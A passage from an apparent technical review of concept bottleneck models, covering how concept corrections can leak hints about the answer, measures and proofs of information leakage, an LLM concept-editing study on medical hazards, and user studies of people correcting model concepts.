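The 0% error on birds is less impressive than it looks. Every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so the full list of "true" values identifies the species. A person looking at one photograph would not have that list.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with written captions. An image-reading language model describes the picture, a filter removes the names of classes, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. The researchers then rank the most important phrases for each class by how much masking each phrase lowers the classifier's score for that class.

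To test corrections, the researchers took the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset and added one phrase to every caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on the everyday objects of CIFAR-100, and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds.

The added phrase was the top-ranked one for the image's true class, so choosing it required knowing that class. The researchers had also picked the phrase because it raises the classifier's score for that class. The procedure does not check whether the phrase is true of the image, so a bird photographed from behind could receive a phrase about its breast. The experiment confirms that the classifier responds to the phrases, but it is weak evidence of what a person would achieve by correcting a caption. The paper does not report what happens when a top phrase from a wrong class is added, which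 would have been a useful comparison.

In a third design, the hint is harder to spot. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its model gives each concept one strength for the image and another for the name of each class. For each class, it multiplies each concept's two strengths and adds up the five largest products. It then chooses the class with the highest total.

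The correction raised the image strength of every concept labeled as present. On the ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edits fixed 41% of the wrong answers and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong. On birds, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, with 61% of wrong answers fixed and 9.9% of right ones made wrong. This kind of edit was the best of five that Shi and colleagues compared on the same test images. Raising the strengths four times as much lowered accuracy below its starting point on both datasets.

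The concept labels came from an object detector, which searched each image only for concepts on the list for its true class. A label of "present" therefore also gives information about the class. When Shi and colleagues discarded every concept that the detector had not searched for, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, although this step adds no information about what is in the picture. They present this result as a check on their labelling and do not connect it with the corrections, but the increase is nearly as large as the gain from correcting concepts. Much of the gain from correction may therefore have come from the information that the labels give about the class.

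The most literal correction, replacing the whole list with the labels, cut accuracy to 49.4% on ImageNet and 58.6% on birds. Shi and colleagues point out that this discards the strengths of the concepts and produces lists unlike those the model learned from. The labels were also incomplete, so some of these "corrections" introduced errors. When people checked a sample of strongly detected concepts that were outside the detector's search and that the labels counted as absent, 73% were in the picture.

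### What wrong edits can show

If a model becomes more accurate after its concept list is corrected, that is weak evidence that the list is a faithful explanation. A large gain may occur because the corrections hint at the answer, and a small one may mean either that the list had few errors or that the model makes little use of it. Deliberately adding errors avoids both problems, because the errors don't hint at the right answer and can have a large effect even when the original list was perfect. If the model's accuracy stays the same as the list is filled with errors, its answers probably don't depend on the list.

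Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *REC-CBM* on a model that grades students' written answers. The model scores each answer on seven or eight rubric items, such as the use of evidence, and computes the grade from those scores. The researchers took the scores the model was most confident in and replaced them with the labelled score, a random one or a deliberately wrong one. No teachers took part. Two language models produced the labels, and three experts reviewed them.

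The table shows the percentage of right answers under each kind of edit, alongside results from Shi and colleagues. Their "random" edit raised concepts according to shuffled labels. Mohler contains short answers on computer science, ASAP 2.0 contains essays, and MOCHA contains answers about reading passages.

| Dataset | No edit | True labels | Random or shuffled labels | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
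| Mohler (4 of 8 scores edited) | 70 | 75 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| ASAP 2.0 (all 8 edited) | 64 | about 70 | about 30 | about 30 |
| MOCHA (all 7 edited) | 72 | about 75 | about 28 | about 28 |
| ImageNet | 81.7 | 87.1 | 81.1 | not tested |
| Birds | 76.5 | 83.2 | 53.5 | not tested |

Zhao and colleagues call the contrast between small gains and large losses the key sign of faithfulness. The losses are better evidence than the gains because they show that the grade depends heavily on the rubric scores. But part of the contrast comes from the design of the test. About 70% of the model's rubric scores on Mohler were already right, and probably a higher share of the confident ones, so a true label often left the score unchanged, while a wrong label almost always changed it.

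Some loss was also to be expected, because the final step receives only the rubric scores. The test cannot show whether the model based its score for "use of evidence" on the evidence in the essay or on something else, such as the essay's length. The MOCHA figures also need some caution, because their starting accuracy of 72% is well above 64.2%, the best accuracy for that dataset in the paper's main results.

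Shi and colleagues shuffled the labels, which kept the number of edits per image the same but broke the link between each label and its concept. This lowered accuracy by 23 points on birds but by less than one point on ImageNet, perhaps because the ImageNet model has 4,751 concepts and raising a few at random seldom affects the ones that matter. True labels did much better than shuffled ones in both cases, so it matters which concepts the edit raises. The comparison does not settle whether the gain came from a hint about the class, since shuffling the labels also destroys any such hint. A tester could check this by raising concepts that are on the true class's list but missing from the picture. If accuracy rose just as much, the hint would explain the gain.

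Shi and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly, with a deletion test. Removing the three concepts that contributed most to each ImageNet prediction cut accuracy from 81.7% to 12.9%, while removing three contributing concepts chosen at random cut it only to 47.8%. The explanation's ranking of concepts is therefore informative about what the model used.

As another control, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own concept predictions to yes or no and fed them back as if they were corrections. With the robot rule's own concepts, every design gained more from true values than from its own rounded predictions, so the benefit did not come from rounding. On lists of concepts that software had generated or labelled, rounding alone did about as much damage as correcting, which is a sign of leakage (information in the predictions beyond the named concepts).

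Changing a concept to a wrong value may have no effect even if the model uses that concept, because another concept may be enough on its own to produce the same answer, as with missed payments and short history in the loan model. A tester can edit several concepts together, or use the explanation to predict each new answer and check whether the model gives it. The second test is stricter, because accuracy can fall even when the answers change in ways the explanation did not predict.

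### Editing the concepts inside a language model

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether editing a language model's internal concepts could stop it from missing medical emergencies. A control with random edits changed the study's conclusion. The model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. A physician described 132 hazardous cases, of which the model had caught 47 and missed 85.

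For each case, the researchers selected the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and set them to a fixed level. Setting them to zero worked best, correcting 17 of the missed cases but making the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and spoiled 29. The difference was not statistically significant.

The best edit switched the hazard concepts off, which is also odd. If the concepts did what their names describe, switching them off should have made the model miss more hazards, and switching them on should have helped. Basu and colleagues also tried setting the concepts to realistic levels taken from cases the model had caught. The better of these edits fixed 19 cases and spoiled 24.

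Chance may explain much of the pattern. The baseline replies were randomly sampled, and the model caught 36% of the hazards in them. If an edit only produced a new reply, and all the cases were equally hard, the model would catch about 36% of the hazards it had missed and miss about 64% of those it had caught. The random edits came close to those rates, fixing 31% of the misses and spoiling 62% of the catches.

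This experiment differs somewhat from concept correction as Koh and colleagues describe it, because a statistical procedure chose all 20 concepts, rather than a person looking at a case and identifying a concept the model had got wrong. A physician's corrections might work better. But the study shows that editing a model's named concepts does not necessarily have the effect their names suggest.

Three other methods, tried on the general-purpose model Qwen 2.5 7B, did little better. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time, so the activity did contain information that distinguishes the two. The most successful method pushed the activity in a direction typical of hazards the model had caught. At high strength, it corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. At low strength,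 it corrected 5, fewer than the 7 corrected by pushing in a random direction. Another method adjusted 20 internal features associated with hazards and changed no results.

### Corrections that carry over to new cases

Correcting one case does not change the model. If the bank's concept model labels a cancelled gym membership as a missed payment, a loan officer will have to correct the same error for every applicant who has cancelled one.

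*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory called CB2M to a trained model so that corrections can be reused. The memory stores the internal encodings of inputs the model got wrong, along with people's corrections. When a new input has a similar encoding, the system can flag a likely mistake or apply the stored correction automatically. The network does not change, so the memory helps only where similar inputs lead to similar mistakes, and it can also repeat a bad correction.

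Explanatory interactive learning changes the model instead. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced an early version in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person marks the parts of an input that should not matter, and training penalises the model for having steep slopes there:

loss = error in the answers + λ × sum of squared slopes for the marked features

The number λ sets how much the marks count. In 2020, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues applied the approach to a network that detected plant disease partly from areas outside the leaf. In 2021, Stammer and others extended it from pixels to concepts, so a person could specify, for example, that colour should not affect the model's answer.

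A model can satisfy this kind of penalty and still use the feature. In the loan model with continuous values, the slope for missed payments is zero for any applicant whose short-history value is higher, but missed payments can still decide the outcome for other applicants. Someone who trains a model to give better-looking explanations should therefore test it by changing the feature rather than by computing the same explanation again.

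*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) proposes a two-step process for correcting models that discover their own concepts. These models scale well because nobody has to label the concepts, but they can learn some that an expert would consider irrelevant or spurious. The expert inspects the concepts and removes the undesired ones, and retraining then aligns the model's reasoning with the expert's preferences. Removal alone may not be enough because the remaining concepts can carry some of the same information. For example, if a bank removed "lives in a poor district", "shops at discount stores" might partly replace it.

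Correcting wrong concepts can make a model better without making its explanations more faithful. If the original explanation listed a spurious concept that the model used, the explanation was faithful and the problem was the model's reasoning. Retraining produces a new model, whose explanations need separate testing.

People can also edit the step that turns concepts into answers, and such an edit applies to every later case. The model built by Shi and colleagues sometimes labelled a picture of a barber chair as a barbershop, because the concept "a customer" counted more toward barbershop than toward barber chair. They made the concept count equally toward both classes. In a sample of 100 images, this corrected five answers and made two correct ones wrong.

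A lasting edit can look harmless and still remove most of the benefit of later corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues imagined an expert who sees that robots of both types have knees and forbids the model from counting knees as evidence against one type. In practice, this made the model ignore knees. It had been detecting them no better than chance, so ignoring them raised its accuracy before any corrections. But knees did matter under the true rule, and correcting every concept raised the edited model's accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unedited model, which ended up more accurate.

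## Why a right correction can make a prediction worse

Correcting concepts usually makes a model's answers more accurate on average, but a true correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the bank refuses only applicants with missed payments, and its model bases each decision on the concept "missed payments" and a side channel, z. The side channel is an extra value that the model computes from the account statements and that has no name or agreed meaning.

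One credit union marks paid bills the way other institutions mark missed ones, so the model gets "missed payments" wrong for all of that credit union's customers. In training, the model learned to set z to 1 for exactly these customers and to apply the rule "refuse if there are missed payments, but do the opposite if z = 1". A customer who has always paid on time gets "missed payments: yes" and z = 1, and the model correctly approves the loan. A loan officer then corrects "missed payments" to "no" but leaves z alone, because nobody can interpret it. Since z is still 1, the rule reverses the "no", and the model refuses the loan.

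If one applicant in ten uses this credit union, the model goes from being right about everyone to being wrong about one applicant in ten once the officer has corrected every mistake.

### Information beyond the name

Koh and colleagues called their design a bottleneck because the input affects the answer only through the predicted concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training makes each concept's representation predict that concept but does not stop it from carrying other information. In the worst case, one representation could encode the whole input and still predict its concept.

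Researchers call this extra information leakage and define it using mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is 0 when the two are unrelated. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the right answer. There are two kinds of leakage:

between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

from the answer: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

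The model's value for "missed payments" can carry more information than the applicant's true payment record does about another concept, such as low income (leakage between concepts), or about the right decision (leakage from the answer).

Leakage is more likely when the concept set is incomplete, meaning that the input X contains information about the answer that the true concepts lack:

I(Y; X | C) > 0

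The vertical bar means "given that C is already known". Suppose large debts also matter to the bank but are not on its concept list. A model trained for accurate decisions might give "missed payments" a value of 0.95 when the applicant has large debts and 0.7 when they do not, and refuse the loan only when the value is above 0.9. Both values round to a correct "yes". If a loan officer confirms the missed payments of an applicant without large debts, the value rises from 0.7 to 1 and the model wrongly refuses. The correction does harm because it erases the leaked information about debts. In the case of the credit union's customer, the harm comes from a side channel that the correction leaves unchanged.

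### The case against leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They considered a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data containing no 4s or 5s. The true values are always "no", so they don't help with the task, but "soft" values such as 0.03 can still carry information about the digit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on artificial data with uninformative concepts. Accuracy was high with soft values and fell to about 0.5 when the model had to round them to yes or no.

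Rounding may not remove all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in yes/no concepts, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes it to concepts irrelevant to the task.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps to examine which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept. None of the maps for "leg color" highlighted the leg. Saliency maps are themselves explanations that may not be faithful to the model, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with uninformative concepts. But the result is plausible, because a model that recognises the species from other parts of the bird can infer the colour of its legs.

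Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how leakage could mislead a doctor. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using a list of concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's information about the spread. The doctor also could not use the listed concepts to check the recommendation, because part of the reason for it is hidden in the value for grade.

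### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn the definitions into scores. Their score for leakage from the answer is:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A similar score, ICL, compares the information shared between pairs of predicted concepts to the information shared between pairs of true concepts.

A model's accuracy alone may not show how well it responds to corrections. On one artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the answers correctly. When a program replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a final step trained on true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short.

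The CTL score's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight test settings. CTL outperformed an older measure in all eight, while ICL did so in only five. The shortfall is an imperfect measure of leakage because, as Parisini and colleagues say, a large shortfall proves leakage but a small one does not rule it out.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a different quantity:

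I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

To measure leakage, Makonnen and colleagues estimate how much the model's concept values add to what the true values already reveal about the answer. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their errors. Some of their estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, and they tested the method mainly on synthetic data. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts.

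In the credit-union example, every needed correction makes the decision wrong, but none of these measures detects the problem. The true payment record already determines the right decision, so no representation can add information about it. CTL, the conditional measure and the surplus accuracy are therefore all 0, and ICL does not apply because there is only one concept.

### What a strict bottleneck costs

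Almudévar and colleagues propose a training penalty that makes each representation predictable from its own concept, so that it carries no other information. To test it, they left some known facts about each image out of the concept list and measured how much the model's representation reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the listed concepts revealed. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with the strictest version of their model. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

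| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, most of the standard model's right answers depended on information not on the list. A milder penalty did much better on Shapes3D, where it cut leakage to 2.5% and kept accuracy at 100%. On CIFAR-10, even the strictest penalty removed little of the leakage.

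The standard models also retained information irrelevant to the task, such as an object's vertical position. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the models' errors, which Almudévar and colleagues attribute to leakage. On the animal photographs, where leakage was low in every model, corrections affected all the designs in nearly the same way.

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) penalise leakage directly by adding a version of the CTL score to the training objective. They consider a concept explanation faithful only if there is no leakage.

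### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because experts cannot foresee and label everything that matters. A model without leakage will then be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to use it. The paper's aim is to control leakage so that it is benign, which requires two conditions. Each representation must divide into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder Rᵢ. R stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except the i-th:

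sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the remainder holds all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the true concepts. Localisation means that the part a correction changes adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would, given everything else. If the model has copied a concept into the remainder, the part a correction changes adds too little information, and corrections may have no effect on the final step.

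Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under idealised assumptions, a model can achieve sufficiency by minimising its error after every concept has been replaced with its true value. Adding this full-correction penalty to training takes only one extra pass through the final step. Espinosa Zarlenga also hypothesises, but does not prove, that localisation tends to follow because networks favour simple solutions.

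The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. A model with 500 unnamed side-channel values, trained with the penalty, identified 73.3% of the species. A model whose final step had learned only from true concepts, which leaves little room for leakage, identified 47.6%. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the leaky model responded better to corrections. Without the penalty, several kinds of leaky model hardly improved when their concepts were corrected, although all of them improved when all 112 attributes were used.

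Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models used the concepts. For each species, the models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights in the final step, close to the 4.5 shared by two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is good evidence that the models use the concepts in similar ways, but not that the concepts account for the leaky model's answers. The 500 unnamed values could together determine the outcome even if each has a small weight, and a value with a small weight can matter if it varies widely. These values presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

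Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining a model's prediction with explaining the correct answer. If a model computes its answer from the listed concepts alone, the list and the formula explain that answer completely, even when it is wrong, though they cannot explain why the correct answer is correct.

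### A proof that the two conditions are not enough

If the credit union's customers are as likely as other applicants to have missed payments, the credit-union example satisfies both conditions, yet corrections still do harm. Sufficiency holds because z adds no information about the answer once the true concept is known. Localisation holds because the predicted concept and z together determine the answer as fully as the true concept does.

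Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove a stronger result, in which the average harm has no upper limit. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. Their construction can be put in terms of loans. A model predicts how much the bank will lose on a loan, in thousands of dollars: 1 if the applicant has missed payments (C), plus 10 if they have a hidden debt (U), which is not on the concept list. Each is present in half of the applicants, independently of the other. The side channel z is 1 if the predicted concept and the debt differ, and 0 if they match. The final step can therefore work out the debt by comparing z with the concept:

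prediction = c + 10 × (1 if c and z differ, otherwise 0)

Consider an applicant with missed payments and no hidden debt, for whom the model has wrongly predicted "no missed payments":

| | Missed payments | z | Debt inferred | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | | no | 1 |
| Before correction | no | 0 | no | 0 |
| After correction | yes | 0 | yes | 11 |

Correcting the concept removes an error of 1 but creates an error of 10. The side channel was computed to match the wrong concept, so when only the concept is corrected, the final step infers the wrong debt.

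If the detector is wrong with probability p and the debt has size b, the average squared error rises from p to b²p. Localisation holds exactly. Sufficiency falls short by an amount that approaches 0 as p does, and is about 0.08 bits out of 1 when p is 1%. Verghese and colleagues can bring the model as close to sufficiency as they like, while making the average harm as large as they like, by choosing a small enough p and a large enough b.

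The increase in squared error can be arbitrarily large only if the losses can grow without limit. Relative to the variance of the losses, the increase is always less than 4p, or under 4% when p is 1%. But every correction that changes a wrong value still makes the prediction worse.

The theorem is also consistent with part of the earlier paper. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that no property of the representation alone can make corrections useful, because their effect also depends on the final step. The proof shows how bad that effect can be when the final step is unsuitable.

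### Correcting some concepts but not others

The full-correction penalty puts no direct limit on what happens after three corrections out of fifty. Few people will check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues distinguish harm after all the corrections from partial harm, which arises when only some have been made. They propose a second penalty for training:

step penalty = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

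The penalty is 0 when an extra correction helps or changes nothing. During training, the program randomly picks a set of already corrected concepts and one more to correct, because there are too many combinations to try. The penalty can change the side channel and the final step but not the concept predictions, so the model cannot lower it by making those predictions worse.

They first used synthetic data with five named concepts, so they could check all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. With neither penalty, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state, where the average error was higher than with no corrections. When the answer depended more on unlisted concepts, more orders were harmful and full correction did more harm, but the worst harm from partial correction did not grow.

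For the bird photographs, they drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes each and trained three models per list, one with neither penalty, one with the full-correction penalty and one with both. They tested each model with corrections made in 512 random orders. Less complete lists were associated with more harm on every measure, this time including the worst partial harm.

Without the full-correction penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error by 0.0198. With the penalty, it lowered the error by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the sampled correction orders still passed through a harmful state before all 50 concepts were corrected. Adding the step penalty cut this to 51.4%. Accuracy before any corrections stayed near 78% throughout.

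The remaining harm was very small on average. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right species. The worst partial harm averaged 0.0054 with the full-correction penalty alone, equivalent to lowering that probability from 60% to 59.7%. With both penalties it averaged 0.0004. An order counted as harmful if the average error rose by more than a hundred-millionth at any point, so the 51.4% measures how common harm was, not how serious it was.

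These averages cover 2,374 test photographs, and a tiny average change can hide large changes in individual cases. If a correction helps most birds and ruins the prediction for a few, the state may count as harmless. Verghese and colleagues do not report how often a correction turned a right answer into a wrong one, which someone correcting a single case would want to know.

A program made all the corrections by copying the dataset's labels, taking the concepts in random order. A person might have misread some labels or started with the concepts that looked most suspicious. Many of the changes would only have confirmed a value that was already correct, for example by raising 0.8 to 1. Some of the measured harm may have come from noisy labels in the dataset rather than from leakage.

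### Updating the side channel

The theorem assumes that a correction leaves the side channel unchanged. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop this assumption. For each input, their model estimates how the concepts and the unnamed values vary together. When someone corrects the concepts, it shifts the expected unnamed values accordingly:

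new value = old value + Σᵣc Σcc⁻¹ × (corrected concepts − predicted concepts)

Here Σᵣc measures how the unnamed values vary with the concepts, and Σcc measures how the concepts vary with each other. With one concept and one unnamed value, the multiplier is the slope of a line that predicts the unnamed value from the concept. In the credit-union example, a suitable slope would change z from 1 to 0 when the officer corrects the concept, and the model would still approve the loan.

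This works only if the model learns the right slope, and nothing changes if it treats the concepts and the side channel as unrelated. Marcou and colleagues report that their models were more accurate than comparable ones without a side channel when the concept set was incomplete, and still responded well to corrections. But the explanation becomes harder to follow, because correcting one visible concept changes several values that nobody can interpret.

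Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict the connections by having designers specify which concepts may affect which answers. Training discourages heavy use of an optional side channel, and the researchers also measure how much the predictions rely on that channel.

### Reading the list for one prediction

As with the credit union's customer, a concept list can be wrong even when the model's answer is right, because the model has compensated for the mistake elsewhere. A reader cannot use leakage scores to check whether this has happened for a particular prediction, because the scores describe a whole model or one concept across many inputs.

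A tester with access to the model can check a single prediction more directly by rounding every listed concept to yes or no, replacing the side channel with values from other inputs, and recomputing the answer. If the answer stays the same, the listed concepts were probably enough to produce it. If it changes, something not on the list may have mattered. For the credit union's customer, using z from almost any other applicant would turn the approval into a refusal and show that the model relied on z. However, the replacement values may form combinations unlike any in the training data, so a changed answer is a reason to investigate rather than proof of leakage.

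## What people do with explanations and corrections

In most experiments on concept correction, a program copied the true values from the dataset's labels. In practice, a loan officer would have to notice that a value was wrong, know the right one and decide whether to trust the model's new answer. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people made the corrections themselves.

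### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

In the first study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology decided whether each of ten photographs showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", gave a second opinion, which was right for seven of the ten. Every participant saw the predicted concepts and could move a slider for each one between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), which immediately updated the model's answer. One of the two groups also saw saliency maps.

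In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack. In every game but the first, they saw advice from a model that used concepts such as the total of the player's hand. A move counted as right if it matched a published strategy guide, regardless of the game's outcome. Half of the groups had a model that was correct on 98.9% of test hands, and the other half had one that was correct on 81.3%. For each model, one group saw only the advice, a second also saw the concepts, a third could also change them, and a fourth had saliency maps as well.

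The table gives the p-values for accuracy. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Participants | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Made corrections, against had sliders but made none | Dermatology practitioners | 0.46 |
| Made corrections, against had sliders but made none | Blackjack players | 0.195 |
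| Made corrections, against had no sliders | Blackjack players | 0.27 |
| Saw concepts, against saw only the advice | Blackjack players | 0.042 |

Corrections did not significantly improve accuracy in either study. Practitioners who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time, and those who made none 78.0%. Blackjack players did better when they saw the concepts, but the evidence is weak. Furby and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test, which can also detect harm, would roughly double the p-value from 0.042 to 0.084. The researchers also report ten tests and mention no adjustment for their number.

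The tests are still a better guide than the published accuracy figures for Blackjack. The average reported for everyone who used a model is identical to the average for the group that saw only the model's advice, which looks like a copying error.

### More accurate concepts, similar answers

People's corrections mostly made the concept values more accurate. The main exception was the accurate Blackjack model, whose concepts were already right 99.8% of the time. But these edits mostly did not improve the models' own answers. Only the less accurate Blackjack model did as well as before or better.

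Furby and colleagues suggest that the models and the participants relied on different concepts. That is plausible, since only 14 of the practitioners' 93 changes and 29 of the players' 243 altered the model's answer. But people probably made many of the changes just to see what the model would do. The paper counts a change as an error correction if the person changed that concept only once for that case and set it close to 0 or 1. By this definition, 45 of the practitioners' changes and 160 of the players' were not error corrections. A model's accuracy after such a change is weak evidence of how it responds to a sincere correction.

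Many people also ignored the sliders. Seven of the 12 practitioners used them, as did 23 of the 52 players who had them. With so few people making corrections, the studies could easily have missed a real benefit. The practitioners also had no patient history and only one photograph per case, so their task differed from ordinary clinical work.

People may be better at correcting a model when they are the authority on its concepts. In an earlier study that Furby and colleagues cite, users edited the concepts in a document recommendation system, and its recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. Those users were correcting a description of their own interests, which they knew better than anyone could learn from a dataset.

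### Agreement and misplaced trust

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. When practitioners left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the images. When they changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original answer 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that corrections helped practitioners match their trust to the model's accuracy (p = 0.03). But the practitioners chose which images to make changes on, and they may have made those changes because they already disagreed with the model.

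The paper also reports that agreement rose from 65.6% to 78.1% after corrections. The higher figure includes matches with any answer the model gave for an image, before or after the changes. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, either one counted as agreement once a change had flipped the model's answer. Agreement with the model's final answer was 65.6%, the same as at the start.

There are still signs of misplaced trust. Judging from the published averages, when the model was wrong, practitioners gave the same wrong diagnosis about half the time. They may have followed the model or found the same images difficult. A group working without the model would have helped to separate these explanations.

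On the about 60 moves where blackjack players changed concepts, they agreed with 76.7% of the original advice and 83.3% of the final advice. Furby and colleagues warn that corrections can lead to over-trust, especially among non-experts, because agreement increased without a significant gain in accuracy. Some players may instead have moved the sliders until the advice matched the move they already wanted to make, in which case the added agreement would reflect confidence in themselves.

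The players' ratings of the explanations were no better a guide. Players who saw only the accurate model's advice rated its "explanations" 0.74 out of 1 on average, the same as players who could see and change its concepts.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

A much larger pair of studies, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit under some conditions. The first analysed results from 363 people who judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the second from 342 people who tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone, to see the model's prediction, to see its six concepts as well, or to see the concepts and be able to change them. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

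On the emails, people working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw the model's prediction reached 81%, and both groups that saw concepts reached 83%. The three groups with help from the model did not differ significantly. The concepts seem to have been most useful when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw only the prediction were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw the concepts but could not change them (p = 0.047).

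Participants mainly changed concepts that the model had got wrong, as the models' designers intended. Across the two studies, the concept models improved on a prediction alone only when people found the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily and actively used the controls. The bird task meets the first two conditions, because few people know these sparrows but anyone can look for a striped chest. An "operational tone" in an email is harder to identify because it is more a matter of opinion.

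The third condition is harder to interpret because some of the comparisons leave out people who could change the concepts but never did. This may remove the least attentive people from that group but not from the others, so part of the apparent benefit of using the controls could come from the remaining people's greater effort.

### Rewriting the model's rules

Correcting a concept changes one case, but some systems let people rewrite the model's reasoning. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a program that approximates a neural network with a readable decision tree. It turns any rules people write back into an equivalent network and can suggest better thresholds. In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them, and the model ended up closer to their own reasoning.

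This is good evidence that editing helps people understand the edited model, but not that the original explanation became more faithful. People can also predict what rules will do more easily when they wrote the rules themselves.

Rules that match a person's reasoning can be less accurate. In a preliminary study with 14 people, most preferred rules that made sense to them over a more accurate set supplied by the researchers. One participant said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic".

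### How correct an explanation has to be

Developers of explainers compete on faithfulness scores, assuming that more faithful explanations help people understand a model better. Earlier tests of this assumption mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, or used images in which people could recognise the object without help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment that varied correctness in steps.

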